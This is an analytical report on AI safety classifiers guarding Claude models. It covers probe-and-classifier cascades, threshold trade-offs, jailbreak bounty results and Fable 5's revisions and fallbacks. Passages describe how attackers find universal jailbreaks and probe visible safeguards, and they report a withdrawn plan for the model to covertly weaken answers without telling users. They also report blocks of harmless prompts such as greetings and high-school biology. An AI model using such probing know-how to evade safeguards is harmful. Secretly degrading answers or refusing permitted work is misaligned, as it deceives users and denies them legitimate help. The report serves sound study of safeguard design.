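Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. Their scores on the attacks were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so one often caught what the other missed. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. The tests don't settle this, because nobody producing the test exchanges was trying to fool the probe. Anthropic also chose the best mix of the two scores using the test data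 itself, which tends to make the result look better than it is, although a simple average did almost as well.

### How a cascade multiplies its rates

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on every request, and a second that needs more compute only on the requests the first one flags. Users don't notice when the first stage flags a request, because the system only passes it to the second. The first stage can therefore flag requests far more readily than a classifier that blocks them by itself.

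Suppose a million harmless requests and a thousand harmful ones arrive. The first stage flags 5% of the harmless requests and 98% of the harmful ones. The second stage blocks 1% of the harmless requests that reach it and 95% of the harmful ones.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 50,000 | 980 |
| Blocked by the second stage | 500 | 931 |
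| Share blocked | 0.05% | 93.1% |

Adding the second stage cuts the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked from 5% to 0.05%. The share of harmful requests caught falls much less, from 98% to 93.1%. Improving the second stage could not raise that share above 98%, because the second stage never examines the 20 harmful requests that the first one misses.

If the first stage uses *c* units of compute per request, the second uses 1, and a share *e* of traffic reaches the second stage, then the average compute per request is *c* + *e*. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The smaller used about a third as much compute as the larger and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, which is 57% less than running the larger model on everything. The smaller model accounted for 77% of the remaining compute, so the best way to save more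 was to reduce the compute used by the first stage.

With a probe, *c* is close to zero. If 5.5% of traffic is passed on, average compute falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure, which matches the reported eightfold reduction.

Cascades differ in what their first stage checks for. In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt. They say OpenAI's cascades begin with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns a sensitive subject such as biology.

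### Where independence fails

The multiplication in the table is correct because the second stage's rates apply to the requests that reach it. Multiplying rates that a developer measured for each stage on all traffic would be incorrect, because it assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently.

A second stage might wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests when used alone. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first stage's, the cascade will block 5% × 1% = 0.05% of harmless requests. But both stages may flag the same harmless request, such as a question about poisonous mushrooms. In the worst case, the first stage also flags every harmless request that the second stage flags, and the cascade blocks the full 1%, twenty times as many.

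In the cascade of two language models, the second stage flagged 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, and the first stage sent it about 10% of traffic. If the two stages were independent, the cascade should have refused about 0.01% of requests, but in production it refused 0.036%. Overlapping mistakes would produce a gap in this direction, though the comparison is rough because some of the refusals were presumably correct and Anthropic's traffic differs from WildChat.

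For harmful requests, overlap between the stages' misses makes little difference to the average catch rate. If the stages separately catch 98% and 95% of these requests, the cascade must catch between 93% and 95%. It matters more that an attacker doesn't send average requests.

An attacker who finds one wording that gets past the classifiers can use it again, so misses are not independent. For a weapons project that needs ten forbidden answers, a universal jailbreak makes the chance of getting all ten close to 100%. If misses were independent, classifiers that miss 6.9% of harmful requests would let all ten through on the first attempt about once in 400 billion tries. Retrying would help the attacker even then, because ten attempts at the same question would succeed at least once about half the time.

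### A month of live traffic

The final system in the 2026 paper runs a probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision combines both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The design itself therefore makes the stages dependent, since a high probe score also counts toward the final decision.

Anthropic ran the system in a shadow trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording what the safeguard would have done without letting it affect users. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of all requests, or about one in 110 of those passed on.

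The table compares this system with three earlier ones and gives the computation each uses as a percentage of the original arrangement's.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
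| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computing. The 3.5% is a share of the computing the older classifiers used, not of the computing needed to run Claude. Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to the main model's computing, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers in the 2025 paper.

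In the table, the final system refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% for Anthropic's own version of the older arrangement, but slightly more than the two systems that came just before it. This improvement is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, which compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The 0.38% came from a different sample and counted conversations rather than requests. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless requests, but the paper defines it as the share of all requests refused, which makes it a trigger rate.

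The evidence that the final system is harder to break is encouraging but thin, because testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the original system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The comparison also isn't controlled, because the systems protected different models and the team changed the bounty rules and half the questions.

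No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Bounty hunters had found none for the cascade of two language models either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A clean result from a bounty programme therefore depends as much on who took part as on the safeguard.

### What Fable 5 uses for cybersecurity

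Fable 5's cyber safeguard has the same design. Anthropic says that a probe screens all traffic, a trained language-model classifier examines whatever the probe flags, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. This description does not give the weights or the share of traffic that reaches the classifier, so outsiders cannot repeat the cascade arithmetic for Fable 5.

Anthropic's method for building the training data differs from the one in the 2025 paper. Anthropic began by collecting cyber exchanges that broke its rules, then altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. Automated red-teaming systems attacked the classifiers, and the team added those attacks to the data over several rounds.

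Anthropic also weighted the data towards long tasks carried out by agents, which it regards as the route to widespread abuse. Someone who wants to break into a company's network gains little from one answer about hacking, but more from an agent that works for hours, reading files, running commands and trying again when something fails. Many of those steps look like routine system administration, and training a classifier mainly on short questions would give it few examples of how they combine into an attack.

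When Anthropic wanted testers to attack similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, it could reuse the language-model classifier, which reads text, but it had to train a new probe on the same data. A probe's weights only work with the activations of one particular model, so each new model needs its own probe, and the developer has to test the probe and classifier together again.

### Why 0.05% and "less than 5%" are not comparable

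The 2026 paper gives a figure of 0.05%, and five months later Anthropic announced a figure of under 5% for Fable 5. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the safeguards had become a hundred times more intrusive.

| | The 2026 paper | Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.05% | Less than 5% |
| What it counts | Requests | Sessions |
| Subjects covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, distillation |
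| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 |

One difference is whether the rate counts sessions or requests. A session with a hundred requests has a hundred chances to trigger a classifier, so the share of sessions affected can be far higher than the share of requests. "Less than 5%" is also an upper limit, so the true figure could be much lower.

The subjects covered matter at least as much. The system in the 2026 paper was built to detect help with weapons, which almost no ordinary user wants, whereas Anthropic had Fable 5's new classifiers fire on whole subjects. Fable 5 has these in addition to the older weapons classifiers.

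The 2025 paper offers a rare comparison of classifiers built with the same method but different coverage. With rules about chemical weapons, the improved classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, more than four times as high.

Anthropic tuned the classifiers in the 2026 paper to interrupt as few people as possible, whereas Fable 5 launched with a wide safety margin.

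The same problem affects comparisons between versions of Fable. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the new cyber safeguards than from Fable 5's. The reduction came partly from more accurate classifiers and partly from a decision to let the public model search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had blocked. Anthropic does not say how much each contributed, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much the classifiers improved.

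## Setting and revising how readily the classifiers fire

Interruptions fell from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 because the classifier became more accurate and Anthropic changed what it blocks. Raising the classifier's threshold, the score above which the system blocks a request, reduces blocks immediately and could have produced the same fall. Users notice much the same thing whichever change the provider makes, but the effect on misuse can be very different.

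### Raising the threshold or improving the classifier

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones reach both an old classifier and a more accurate replacement. Each classifier scores every request from 0 to 1, and the provider can set the threshold at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

| Threshold | Old classifier: wrong blocks | Old classifier: misses | New classifier: wrong blocks | New classifier: misses |
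|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 800 | 4 | 300 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 12 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

The provider starts with the old classifier at a threshold of 0.3 and wants fewer than 800 wrong blocks. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cuts wrong blocks to 300 but increases misses from 4 to 12. Installing the new classifier at 0.3 also cuts wrong blocks to 300, and misses stay at 4.

These two changes are hard to tell apart by the number of firings alone. At a threshold of 0.3, the old classifier fires 896 times, with 800 wrong blocks and 96 right ones. Raising the threshold reduces the total to 388, and using the new classifier at 0.3 reduces it to 396. With either change, the provider can announce that blocks have fallen by more than half.

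A provider can also make both changes at once. The new classifier at 0.5 fires 190 times, 79% less often than the original setup, but it misses 10 harmful requests. The provider could truthfully announce a more accurate classifier and far fewer blocks, even though two and a half times as much misuse now gets through.

Thresholds can't be compared directly between classifiers, because retraining changes the distribution of a classifier's scores. A threshold of 0.3 may be stricter on one classifier than on another. Two classifiers can be compared fairly by setting their thresholds to produce the same number of one kind of error, then counting the other kind. When each wrongly blocks 300 requests, for example, the old classifier misses 12 harmful requests and the new one misses 4. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes in this way.

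A change of policy can make a classifier's firing rate and miss rate look better even if the classifier is no better at recognising attacks. If a provider starts to permit searches for software vulnerabilities, searches that the classifier should previously have blocked now count as harmless. The provider will usually retrain the classifier to let them pass, so it fires less often. The miss rate may fall too, because a search that gets through no longer counts as a miss.

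### The threshold search in the 2025 paper

The system in the 2025 paper had separate classifiers for the request and the answer, so Sharma and colleagues had two thresholds to set. They tried many combinations and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks, provided that the whole system stayed within three limits on false positives:

- On conversations of several turns from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate of the unguarded model.
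- On single requests from WildChat, the false positive rate could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts worded to look harmful, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points.

If *a* is the threshold for requests and *b* the threshold for answers, the search looks for the pair that maximises

caught(*a*, *b*), subject to wrong<sub>i</sub>(*a*, *b*) ≤ limit<sub>i</sub> for each collection *i*,

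where "caught" is the share of jailbreaks blocked and "wrong" is the false positive rate, or the increase in it, on one of the three collections.

The team had to search for the two thresholds together because either classifier can block a conversation, so mistaken blocks by both count toward the same limit. If each classifier wrongly blocks 0.3% of conversations when used alone, the pair will wrongly block between 0.3% and 0.6%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes, and this could exceed the limit of half a percentage point. A stricter setting for one classifier may therefore require a laxer setting for the other, and the team can find out which pair of settings catches more attacks only by testing the classifiers together.

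The model refuses some harmless requests even without the classifiers, so two of the limits apply only to the increase in refusals over an unguarded model. The OR-Bench limit is ten times as high as the one for ordinary multi-turn conversations, which makes sense because OR-Bench prompts are written to provoke mistakes.

The method lets a provider make its users a clear promise, and the provider can check most of that promise with ordinary conversations. Its weakness is that an average limit can be met even when a few people are blocked often. If 1% of conversations are about chemistry and all the wrong blocks fall on them, a limit of 0.5% would allow the system to wrongly block half of all chemistry conversations. Refusals did rise more on chemistry questions, but the search had no separate limit for that subject.

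The other half of the search depends on the collection of jailbreaks. The team built it from known techniques, attacks by its own testers, and transformations such as ciphers and translation, all aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. It then dropped any prompt that did not get a harmful answer from a model without safeguards. The chosen thresholds are therefore the best against these attacks, and someone using a different method may find a different pair of weak spots.

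Thresholds only partly explain why the later classifiers in that paper interrupted so few people. The team had set the prototype's thresholds to favour robustness. To reduce its many refusals, they greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects, recalibrated the thresholds and varied the training examples in more ways. The later version had rules covering the same four types of weapon, but it refused far less traffic than the prototype and stopped more of the replayed attacks. A higher threshold alone cannot reduce both kinds of error, so the classifiers must have become more accurate, at least against attacks designed for the older system.

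### What a miss costs relative to a wrong block

The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrong block. In the invented table, lowering the old classifier's threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 stops 18 more harmful requests and adds 200 wrong blocks, or about 11 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 0.3 stops only 8 more and adds 500 wrong blocks, or about 63 for each one stopped. A provider that considers a miss as bad as 50 wrong blocks should stop at 0.5, while one that considers it as bad as 100 should go down to 0.3.

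A more accurate classifier changes which threshold the provider should choose. With the new classifier, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds only about 33 wrong blocks for each additional harmful request stopped. The provider that considers one miss as bad as 50 wrong blocks should now lower it. It ends up with 300 wrong blocks, the same as before, but 4 misses instead of 12. Users would notice no improvement, because the provider has used all of the added accuracy to catch more misuse.

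The same reasoning gives a rule for a single request. Let *p* be the probability that the request is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a wrong block. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If missing a harmful request is 199 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request with more than a 0.5% chance of being harmful. Nearly all requests just above that threshold are harmless, but blocking them is still correct by the provider's own values. In practice, providers apply this rule by using a safety margin.

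A classifier's score is usually not the probability used in the rule, because training data contain a far higher share of misuse than real traffic does. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, but only one live request in 10,000 is. A score of 0.99 would mean odds of 99 to 1 that a training example is harmful. Multiplying by the live odds of 1 to 9,999 gives odds of 1 to 101 for a live request, or a probability of about 1%. The provider in the last example should block that request but allow one with a score of 0.9, for which the probability is less than 0.1%. An attacker can also lower the score by disguising a request, which is a reason to set the threshold lower than this calculation suggests.

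Nobody can calculate *M* for a biological weapon with any confidence. Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem by setting a limit on false positives and accepting whatever misses remained. For Fable 5, Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in biology. It blocked almost everything at launch because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", according to its August post on biology safeguards. A fixed limit on false positives may permit too many misses, while a demand for almost no misses may leave a whole profession unable to use the model.

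The harm done by misses and wrong blocks also changes over time. A stronger model helps an attacker more, so each miss does more damage, and a provider may need to lower its threshold for a new version even if its classifier has not changed. As capable rival models spread, an attacker gains less from a miss because the same help is available elsewhere. A wrong block does less harm if the request goes to a good older model instead of being refused outright. A threshold that was reasonable when it was set could therefore be too high or too low a few months later.

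### July: one technique blocked and more routine coding flagged

The 1 July revision made Fable 5's classifiers fire more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic reported that the new cybersecurity classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also wrongly blocked more requests during routine coding and debugging.

The policy on cybersecurity stayed the same. Fable 5's safeguards were already meant to cover the search for vulnerabilities, but the report showed that the classifier missed some requests of this kind. The new classifier closed that gap but was worse at telling these requests from ordinary debugging. Anthropic did not mention the threshold. For programmers, the effect resembled a lower threshold in this one area, because the classifier missed fewer requests it was meant to block and wrongly blocked more harmless ones.

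The 99% is one of the few published catch rates for any of Fable's revisions, but it applies only to a single technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognise. It does not measure how the classifier would perform against a technique that nobody had reported yet. Anthropic added that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, its researchers agreed that both were extremely strong. This outside testing is welcome, but it does not provide a comparison of misses before and after the change.

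Anthropic gave no figure for the additional requests blocked by mistake. Some users concluded that the model had got worse. The developer paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the model was unchanged and a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had disclosed the side effect in general terms, but few people would have guessed from its remark about debugging that the hardest tasks would be affected.

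### August: 85% fewer biology fallbacks

The August revision, by contrast, rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier to fire less readily. Anthropic measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. That figure combines products whose users ask different things, so the change may have been larger or smaller in the chat app than in a programming tool.

Anthropic continued to block harmful and dual-use work and changed only how it treated requests that were almost certainly harmless. It says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones when the differences are subtle. By this account, the company narrowed its safety margin because a more accurate classifier made a wide margin less necessary.

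Anthropic illustrated the update with a diagram in which requests run from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right, and the blocking boundary moves to the right. Raising the old classifier's threshold would produce the same picture, so the diagram doesn't show whether the updated classifier ranks requests more accurately or ranks them as before and blocks fewer.

The only published evidence on misses is Anthropic's statement that it verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99% or 90% of the time, and the post doesn't give a catch rate for either version of the classifier.

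For every 100 biology fallbacks at launch, there are now about 15. The claim that misses did not rise can therefore be true only if at most 15 of the original 100 were on harmful or dual-use requests, and the other 85 or more were on requests Anthropic had no lasting reason to block. If 20 were on harmful or dual-use requests, for example, the new classifier must now be missing at least 5 of them, or a quarter.

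That is quite believable. An outside tester, seconds0, gave 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, to the earlier version of Fable 5. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The tester counts all 43 blocks as false positives, a rate of 36%, although 11 were on virology, which Anthropic still restricts. Even so, safeguards that blocked every high-school biology question had a lot of room to be loosened without causing harm. Anthropic could settle the question by running both classifiers on the same set of harmful and dual-use requests and publishing the two catch rates.

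### September: a new policy and a more accurate classifier

Anthropic changed its policy with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. According to the system card, anyone can now use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, the text programmers write, but Anthropic still blocks searching for them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files users receive. Anthropic explains that defenders usually have the source code, while an attacker often has only the binary, so searching binaries is more commonly an offensive technique. Over the summer, Anthropic had already written in a post on its framework for judging jailbreaks that it wanted defenders to be able to scan their code with its models.

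This change alone would have reduced interruptions. Anthropic reports around 60% fewer for Claude Code users, but that figure counts every intervention by the cyber safeguards, including some that were correct under the old policy. The software company Waxell restates the figure as 60% fewer false positives, which is a stronger claim. The baseline is also uncertain. Anthropic compared the new safeguards with the "previous" ones on Fable 5, and if that means the July classifier, part of the reduction only reversed July's increase.

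The system card has a better test of accuracy. Anthropic took a sample of cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as writing secure code, patching known flaws or responding to an incident. Anthropic considered this work legitimate both before and after the policy change, so any block on it was a mistake. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5 did.

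By itself, this result could still have come from a higher threshold. To rule that out, one has to look at misses, and the card reports several results on them:

- On a collection of harmful cyber requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score for the share caught.
- They fired consistently across all of Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so that Fable 5.1 did about as well as Opus 4.8, the model that answers in its place.
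- Against an automated attacker that could see when it was blocked, go back and try another approach, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic reran the older models on the updated version of this test, which makes the comparison fairer.

The classifier probably improved, because wrong blocks fell with no measured rise in misses. However, these results would not reveal a small rise. When the classifier gets full marks on a test, that test cannot show whether the classifier has become slightly worse at harder requests. The automated attacker is a more demanding test, but results described as "comparable" could still differ modestly.

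Anthropic also tested the new distinction between source code and binaries on real searches for vulnerabilities. As intended, source-code searches triggered far fewer blocks than they had with Fable 5. But Anthropic drew the sample from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so it excluded any request disguised well enough to escape those probes. Such requests are the ones the classifiers are most likely to miss.

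Anthropic writes in the card that it "opted for a wider safety margin" because of the new model's stronger cyber abilities. It probably means wider than on the less capable Opus 5, since the preceding sentence in the card compares Fable 5.1 with that model. This reading would reconcile the wider margin with the large fall in interruptions. If so, Anthropic was applying the reasoning that a stronger model should have a stricter setting because the same miss does more harm. The biology safeguards did not change in this release.

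The new policy also changed what counts as getting past the safeguards. In tests for the same card, the security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to get Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities in code and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrate them. Anthropic did not count this as a failure because its current policy permits it. In June, the model had been suspended after a report of very similar behaviour. Comparisons between the jailbreak records of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have to account for this change in policy.

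The remaining mistakes still measurably lower performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so any gap between their scores on the same test comes from the safeguards or from chance. As paddo points out, Anthropic's published results show Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The classifiers probably interrupted more than 5.1% of the tasks, because the older model that takes over a blocked task sometimes completes it.

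### November: the current settings

Blocks fell again with the current version, Fable 5.2. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on its chat app, Claude Code and its office-work tool, Cowork (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

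These three percentages also give a rough idea of what the safeguards had been blocking. If *c* is the share of Fable 5.1's blocks that concerned cybersecurity and the rest concerned biology, then

0.60*c* + 0.40(1 − *c*) = 0.55,

which gives *c* = 0.75. About three-quarters of the blocks would have been for cybersecurity. The published figures are rounded, so the real share could easily be anywhere from a half upwards, but biology was probably the smaller source of interruptions by the autumn.

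The policy appears to have changed little this time. Like Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), writing exploits and most biological research. Most of the reduction therefore probably came from better classifiers, higher thresholds or both. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, which would point to better classifiers, but Pogorelec reports this claim without giving a catch rate for either version.

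Misses have not become less harmful. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a biology exercise from the new system card in which graders estimated how long participants' work would have taken without the model. The estimate was 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The plans were still weak, with none scoring above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the threshold for new weapons. But a model that saves its users more time would normally justify a stricter biology setting, so the 40% reduction makes sense only if the classifier has improved enough to offset it.

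Combining the published reductions shows roughly how far the safeguards have loosened. The table sets Fable 5's blocks at 100 in each subject. The baseline for cybersecurity is the safeguards that Fable 5.1 replaced, and the baseline for biology is the safeguards in place at launch.

| After the revision of | Cybersecurity blocks | Biology blocks |
|---|---|---|
| August (Fable 5) | 100 | 15 |
| September (Fable 5.1) | 40 | 15 |
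| November (Fable 5.2) | 16 | 9 |

By this calculation, cybersecurity blocks have fallen by about 84% and biology blocks by about 91%. These estimates are rough because the September figure covers only Claude Code and counts interventions per session, while the November figures cover three products and count blocks. People may also have changed what they ask as they learned what the model would answer.

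Applying these reductions to the launch figure doesn't establish that Fable 5.2's safeguards now trigger in well under 1% of sessions. The launch figure was an upper limit, and the July classifier raised the true rate by an unknown amount. Also, a session that used to contain five blocks may now contain one and still count as a session in which the safeguards fired.

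## What the user gets when a safeguard fires

Every block leaves the user worse off, and how much depends on what the provider sends back in place of the model's normal answer. Anthropic has used three responses on Fable 5: refusing the request, passing it to a weaker model and telling the user, and having Fable 5 give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. It stopped using the third within two days of launch.

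### Refusal, visible fallback and hidden weakening

| Response | What an ordinary user learns | What a prober learns | What a wrong block costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | That the system blocked the request, and often on which subject | Whether each wording gets through | The whole answer |
| Visible fallback | The same, and which model answered | Whether each wording gets through | The difference in quality between the two models |
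| Hidden weakening | Nothing | Very little, without comparing many answers | Some of the answer's quality, plus whatever the user loses by relying on it |

A prober sends many versions of a request to find one that gets past the safeguard. If the safeguard responds with a refusal or a fallback notice, the prober can see at once whether an attempt has worked. If the provider secretly weakens answers instead, the prober has to judge this from the quality of the answers. Suppose normal answers to a programming task pass an automatic check 80% of the time and weakened answers pass 50% of the time. The prober would need about 25 answers to the same request to tell with 95% accuracy which kind they were getting.

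An honest user has the same difficulty and is much less likely to ask 25 times. The provider can't make an exception for honest users without knowing who they are, and if it knew, it would have no reason to weaken their answers.

When a safeguard fires by mistake, falling back to another model usually harms the user least. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Refusing an average task of this kind would reduce the user's chance of success from 88% to zero, while handing it to Opus would reduce it by about 5 percentage points. On this measure, one wrong refusal harms the user as much as about 17 wrong fallbacks. The fallback therefore probably made Fable 5's wide safety margin easier to accept.

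The fallback also helps malicious users, because Opus may answer the request unless its own safeguards intervene. Anthropic can tolerate this because Opus 4.8 was already public, so an attacker could have asked it directly. According to Anthropic's help page, most blocked queries can fall back to Opus. Some classifiers instead trigger a hard block, which ends the conversation.

### Fallback in the apps and in the API

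Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically, and at launch they always sent the request to Opus 4.8. By August, Anthropic was sending dual-use biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5.1 came out in September.

Developers who use the API have more to do, because a program that looks only for error codes will miss a block. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a blocked request returns the code for technical success, with "refusal" as the reason the answer stopped. The response usually also names a category, which at launch could be offensive cybersecurity, biology, or an attempt to extract the model's summarised thinking. The category helps the developer decide what to do next and distinguish a classifier's block from a refusal by Fable 5 itself, which has the same stop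 reason.

Anthropic's servers can retry a blocked request on Opus, but only if the developer asks for this in every request. No setting turns it on for a whole account, so if the code behind a retry button or a background agent omits the instruction, a blocked request returns a refusal. At launch, the built-in retry didn't work through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, so developers using those services had to run the fallback in their own software.

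After a fallback, the conversation normally stays on Opus because the flagged text is still in the history, and sending it to Fable 5 again would cause another block. One wrong block early in a long task can therefore leave the weaker model to do most of the work. If several agents are working together, only the blocked agent moves to Opus. If a classifier fires partway through an answer, the built-in fallback keeps the text that has already appeared, and Opus continues from there.

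When a request falls back to Opus, someone using another company's app will know only if that company checks the API's usage record and displays what it finds. The record shows which model answered, but later turns on Opus carry no marker of the switch. If a classifier blocks a streamed answer before its first word, the user sees Opus's answer from the start.

Anthropic also changed its billing so that customers would pay little for blocks. It charges by the token, and text that a model has recently processed and cached costs a tenth of the usual input price. Customers who switch models normally lose this discount and pay 1.25 or 2 times the usual input price to cache the conversation again. If the switch follows a block, Anthropic charges them the discounted rate for the cached conversation. It charges nothing for the input to Fable 5 if the classifier fires before any output appears.

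The saving can be noticeable in long tasks. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, twice the price of Opus, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. For an agent with 200,000 tokens of cached conversation, switching to Opus would normally cost at least $1.25 for input tokens, but costs $0.10 after a block. Developers who run the fallback themselves have to claim the discount by resending the identical prompt with a credit token within five minutes, although Anthropic supplies code that does this.

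### The dispute over hidden weakening

Anthropic originally planned to weaken the model's answers to requests about building frontier AI models, with no fallback and no notice to the user. The first version of the system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), gave three examples of how Anthropic might do this: altering the prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or attaching a small set of specially trained weights.

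Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the safeguard could heavily affect a few customers. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to at least 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more traffic than average, so the true share was probably lower.

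One paragraph of a 319-page document described the plan, and researchers found it within hours. One of the first to object was Ready, a software developer who trains small AI models for a travel app. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) argues that ordinary companies now do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago, so the boundary of "frontier" development is unclear. If Claude gives such a company bad advice, the company cannot tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

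That suspicion is more reasonable in organisations where the safeguard affects many requests. Suppose Fable 5 answers 5% of ordinary requests badly, and every weakened answer is also bad. Across all traffic, the hidden safeguard would cause only about one in 170 bad answers. In an organisation where it affected 30% of requests, it would cause about 90% of the bad answers. Most users would have been wrong to blame the safeguard, but they had no way to check.

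Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, accepted in Interconnects that Anthropic was entitled to openly restrict cybersecurity and biology. But Lambert argued that a model is itself "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without notifying its user. Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, and saw the hidden measure as a way to protect the company's market position.

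*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, feared that the policy would hold back medical research that depends on AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

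*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the explanation Anthropic gave when it reversed the policy. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives.

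This is a coherent argument about the number of mistakes, but it doesn't account for how much harm each one does. A user who sees a wrong block can rephrase the request or use another model, while a user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days building on it. The damage might also go beyond missing detail. Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5. The launched version did not increase apparent distress.

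Anthropic announced the change on the evening of 10 June, the day after release. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason. A spokesperson apologised, telling Goldman "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The change addressed the secrecy, but Anthropic still restricts the same kind of work, so it did not resolve Howard's or Neyshabur's objection. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the category.

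### Wrong blocks in the first days

Visible safeguards also drew complaints, because people could see how often they misfired. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* described a block triggered by a greeting. Understanding AI reported a downgrade triggered by the question "What is protein?"

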